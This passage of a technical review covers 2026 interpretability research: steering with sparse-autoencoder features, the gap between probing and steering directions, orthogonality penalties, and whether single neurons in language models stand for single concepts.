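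Steering with one feature has another weakness when completeness is low, because that feature may capture only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Features whose directions are similar to the probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper's method also selects these fragments of the same concept.

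### Probes have the same problem

A linear probe can detect a concept perfectly without providing a way to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the invented names from the real ones without error. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less and invent more, and amplifying an SAE feature for unfamiliar names by up to fifty times did not change its refusals. By contrast, a single direction for output format both predicted whether the model would wrap its JSON in code-block markers and, when added, prevented the markers on every query.

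Galeone and colleagues also compared the direction for detecting invented names with one that causes refusals, and found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They read this as a small but reproducible alignment, but it may come from how they built the directions. They built both from lists of typical first words. Both lists have "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, while "It" appears on opposite sides. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and of equal length, that overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Whatever the cause, the angle did not predict which behaviours they could steer.

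A better predictor of steering success may be how well a concept lines up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured this alignment for 24 families of two-valued concepts in five models. The correlation between alignment and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect.

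Part of the gap follows from how a probe finds its direction. Suppose two classes differ by (1, 1) on average, and within each class the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second 0.04. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, giving weights of (1, 25), so it gives little weight to the noisier first coordinate. But turning a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other means adding (1, 1). Steering along the probe's direction would mostly change the second coordinate, so a later layer that relies on the first would barely respond.

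Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Stronger steering has more effect, so they compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing did. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. A direction between the extremes steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

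### Almost orthogonal features

If overlapping directions cause side effects, reducing the overlaps should reduce the side effects. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried this by penalizing the squared overlaps between the decoder directions of an SAE with 65,536 features. They inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder directions, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on math word problems so that it could adapt to the new features.

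Their theory bounds the difference between an ideal edit and the real one. In the simplest case the bound is proportional to

(d − 1)·μ·(Kσ² + δ²)

where d is the number of features, μ the average squared overlap between two of them, K the number active at once, σ² the variance of their values and δ the size of the edit. Halving every overlap divides μ, and with it the bound, by four.

Geometry limits how far the overlaps can fall. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the term (d − 1)·μ, a feature's total squared overlap with all the others, is at least d/m − 1 on average. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this minimum is about 27.4, while random directions would give about 28.4. The penalty can remove the extra overlap that SAE training produces, but it cannot make so many features nearly perpendicular to all the others. The strictest version also used about a third fewer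 features than the version without a penalty.

Miller and colleagues found 12 features that stand for men's first names and took 30 word problems about men. In each problem they switched off the feature for the man's name, switched on another, and checked the model's solution. Over 3,960 such swaps, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without one. The models solved the problems about equally well with and without the penalty. Results on Llama 3.2 1B showed the same trend.

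In RAVEL's terms, this is mainly an improvement in cause, and the evidence on isolation is weaker. The share of the original solution preserved after the swap was 77.3% with the strictest penalty and 76.3% with no penalty, and the two milder penalties gave lower shares than no penalty. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a name also has no bearing on the arithmetic, so the edit was unlikely to disrupt the sums.

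Mueller and colleagues doubt that orthogonality is the right target. In their experiment, the features had almost perfectly additive effects, yet most were unselective. Mueller and colleagues suggest that SAEs optimised for orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because overlap between directions determines how much an edit to one feature disturbs the readout of another at the same layer, not whether a later layer uses one feature for two purposes. The bound does not count the effects of such dual use as errors, because it treats everything a feature does to the output as part of that feature's proper role. Fine-tuning the model around the SAE might change those later layers too, but Miller and colleagues did not measure how their swaps affected a set of separately labelled concepts, the test that Mueller and colleagues'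 SAEs failed.

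## Whether single neurons in language models already stand for single concepts

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that most neurons in a language model mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was wrong. He had helped establish it as a co-author of the 2020 paper *Zoom In*. If he is right, the MLP layers of language models come close to coordinate disentanglement without any added dictionary. Several groups tested parts of the claim within six weeks, and their results support some parts much better than others.

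### Poles and output vectors

Most recent language models use gated neurons. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate *g* and a second value *u*. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. With *g* = 3, the activation is 5.7 for *u* = 2 and −5.7 for *u* = −2. With *g* = −3, the activation for either value of *u* is about 0.3 in size, so the gate is nearly closed.

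The neuron then adds *a*·*w* to the residual stream, where *a* is its activation and *w* is a fixed output vector. The sign of *a* determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of *w*, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. They often examine each pole separately, because a neuron can have strong positive activations on one kind of text and strong negative ones on another.

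### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known neuron with unrelated meanings is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain this, since a network with too few neurons might assign unrelated features to the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

Cammarata looked at the images again for a single thing they could have in common and proposed a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These cases are the best evidence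 for the V-shape interpretation, since nobody would predict a response to pool tables from the label "cats and cars".

Under the new reading, the neuron still cannot tell cats from cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects both and that the V is their common feature. The neuron's coordinate is therefore disentangled if the factor is "pointed outline" but entangled if the factors are "cat" and "car".

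Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to other, related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

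Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things in single neurons, while recursive generalisation predicts that its neurons will cover broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader categories in the small ones. He also attributes the hard-to-interpret last layer of the original model to its architecture. When he changed the design to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. But InceptionV1 classifies images, so this evidence applies to language models only by analogy.

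### What 90% and 1.7% count

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

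His own project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. A neuron could fail this test while having a single role, for example because GPT-4 described that role badly. In *I Can See Everything*, an October 2026 review of the essay and the reactions to it, thezvi also warns against reading the two figures as a like-for-like rise. Hindustan Times describes a later audit of the old model that makes part of the comparison possible.

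| Model and year of audit | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose short explanation captured over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons in a random sample of 500 with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

Most of the rise thus came from better tools and a different criterion, with no change of model. Only the step from 70% to 90% could reflect a difference between the models, and even those two figures count different units. GPT-2's neurons have no gate and their activations never fall below about −0.17, so each has in effect one pole. In a gated model, a neuron whose positive pole responds to one thing and whose negative pole responds to another counts as two clean poles, although the neuron responds to two things. If every neuron in Qwen3-32B used both poles, and each pole independently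 had a 90% chance of being clean, only 81% of the neurons would be clean on both sides.

The result also depends on how many weak activations one includes. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata counts these other topics as extensions of a single function. He regards the 90% as a rough indication, not a precise measurement.

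### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers of such a model contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, matter less on average.

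Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

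Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from experiments, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The judge guessed the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron caused, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
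- A model wrote text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is easy to tell apart from passages that activate the neuron, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage and the neuron fires strongly in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of the passages it flagged would be correct. The simulation result is better evidence because it shows that the description captures much of what the neuron contributes to the network.

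The loss and the descriptions may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Anticipating unexpected behaviour requires explanations that work on such inputs, and an average over familiar text provides little information about them.

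### What a neuron contributes to the output

The studies so far mostly examine what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they translated neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a change in the residual stream affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

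One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't include the name, because the name comes after the neuron fires.

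Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could serve two unrelated purposes in different contexts without ever serving both at once. The lens also describes vectors by the words they promote, so it could miss a contribution that words don't clearly express.

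The John neuron has a single function, but it fails a test of interventional disentanglement if the factors are individual facts. Setting it to zero to weaken the model's knowledge of the password cracker would also remove the neuron's contribution to the answer about the Gospel. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they swapped a city's country, although they edited subspaces of the residual stream rather than single neurons.

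### Circuits made of neurons

Some earlier evidence against neurons came from comparing them with SAE features in the wrong place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the sizes of the neuron and SAE-feature circuits needed for a task, where a circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour.

The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number to rank the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice. They kept the top *k* units and replaced all the others with their average activations. The score *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and

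faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

A circuit that performs the whole task scores 1. A second test replaced the circuit's units and kept the rest, which should lower the score to 0.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors. The neurons' own activations have a special status that these coordinates, like the residual stream's, lack. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE features.

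In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer as predicted. This intervention is stronger evidence than a label. However, a circuit can be small without each of its neurons having a single meaning, and even grammatical number required a group of neurons.

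### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the label. Cammarata mainly wants to know why things share a neuron. "iy" and "do it yourself" share one for an understandable reason, which counts against arbitrary packing. But the neuron is still entangled for a researcher who wants to switch off "do it yourself" without affecting "iy".

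A loose definition also makes the claim hard to refute, since a determined observer can find some link between almost any two things. Cammarata himself writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer. Stating the unifying concept first and then testing it on new inputs, including near misses, guards against inventing links. The V-shape passes such a test with the dobermann and the pool table. The 90% figure is not backed by a comparable test for each pole.

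A neuron can have a single meaning so narrow that few people would have listed it as a concept beforehand. Cammarata describes one that tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. A model's knowledge of "price" or "pride" might involve hundreds of such neurons. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning alone could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. An accurate inventory of single neurons would miss that combination.

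### Larger models use more neurons per token

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without mixture-of-experts layers). It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models in all four dense families needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

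| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap comes from their model's shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

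The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts tokens before the neurons process them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be smaller there.

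This doesn't contradict the claim that most poles have a single meaning, because the test counts neurons without examining what they mean. But it limits how much that claim helps someone understand a model, because explaining one token of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean combining 286,000 activations, even if each had a perfect label.

### One job per neuron and one neuron per concept

Suppose a model had fifty neurons, each responding to a different US state and nothing else, and suppose texts mentioned all the states equally often. A probe for the concept "US state" that could use only one neuron would find 2% of the mentions, for an F1 score of 0.04, while a probe that summed all fifty neurons would find every mention.

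In Eastwood and Williams's terms, these neurons have high disentanglement, because each represents one concept, but low completeness for "US state", because that concept is spread over fifty of them. Coordinate disentanglement requires both properties, and the audits of poles provide evidence only about disentanglement.

The evidence suggests that single neurons often cover a concept incompletely. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. As steering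 vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods, so neurons that cover a concept incompletely can still be used to control it.

If larger networks divide broad jobs among narrower neurons, as Cammarata reports for cars, their neurons should become easier to label while broad concepts spread across more neurons. The rising count per token fits this account but doesn't confirm it, because the count covers everything a token requires rather than one concept. The earlier work with *k*-sparse probes found the opposite trend on average, but only in models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The 2026 studies did not repeat the measurement on larger models.

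### The residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer

Even if each neuron stood for a single concept, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 MLP layers, but its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. Each layer therefore has four times as many output vectors as the stream has dimensions, and at most a quarter of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another. If each neuron contributed a different concept, the stream would have to be in superposition.

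But many neurons probably contribute to the same concepts. At 286,000 neurons per token, the model needs about 4,600 in an average layer. If each of these wrote a separate feature of equal strength in a random direction, the false signal from the others in any one readout would typically be about 0.9 times the true signal, too much for a later layer to read each feature reliably. This estimate is crude, because real activations differ in strength and their directions are not random, but it suggests that later layers mostly use combinations of neurons' outputs. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let neurons in different layers add to the same concept.

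In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use their full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites as evidence a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components, which produced fewer active components than there are neurons.

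The J-lens gives a partial view of the stream itself. At each layer, its vectors outnumber the layer's dimensions, and only a few are strongly active at a time, typically about 25 concepts according to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*. Superposition requires this kind of sparse activity. The large number of vectors is weaker evidence for superposition, because the lens assigns vectors to words, and a vocabulary has far more words than a layer has dimensions.

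A neuron can stand for a single concept even when the residual stream is in superposition, by suppressing interference from other concepts much as the outputs of the toy network did. An MLP layer would then resemble the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, with activations that form a longer and sparser vector than its input. But these activations contain only what the MLP layer computes. Attention layers also write to the residual stream, and a concept that they move from one token to another may have no corresponding neuron at the second token.
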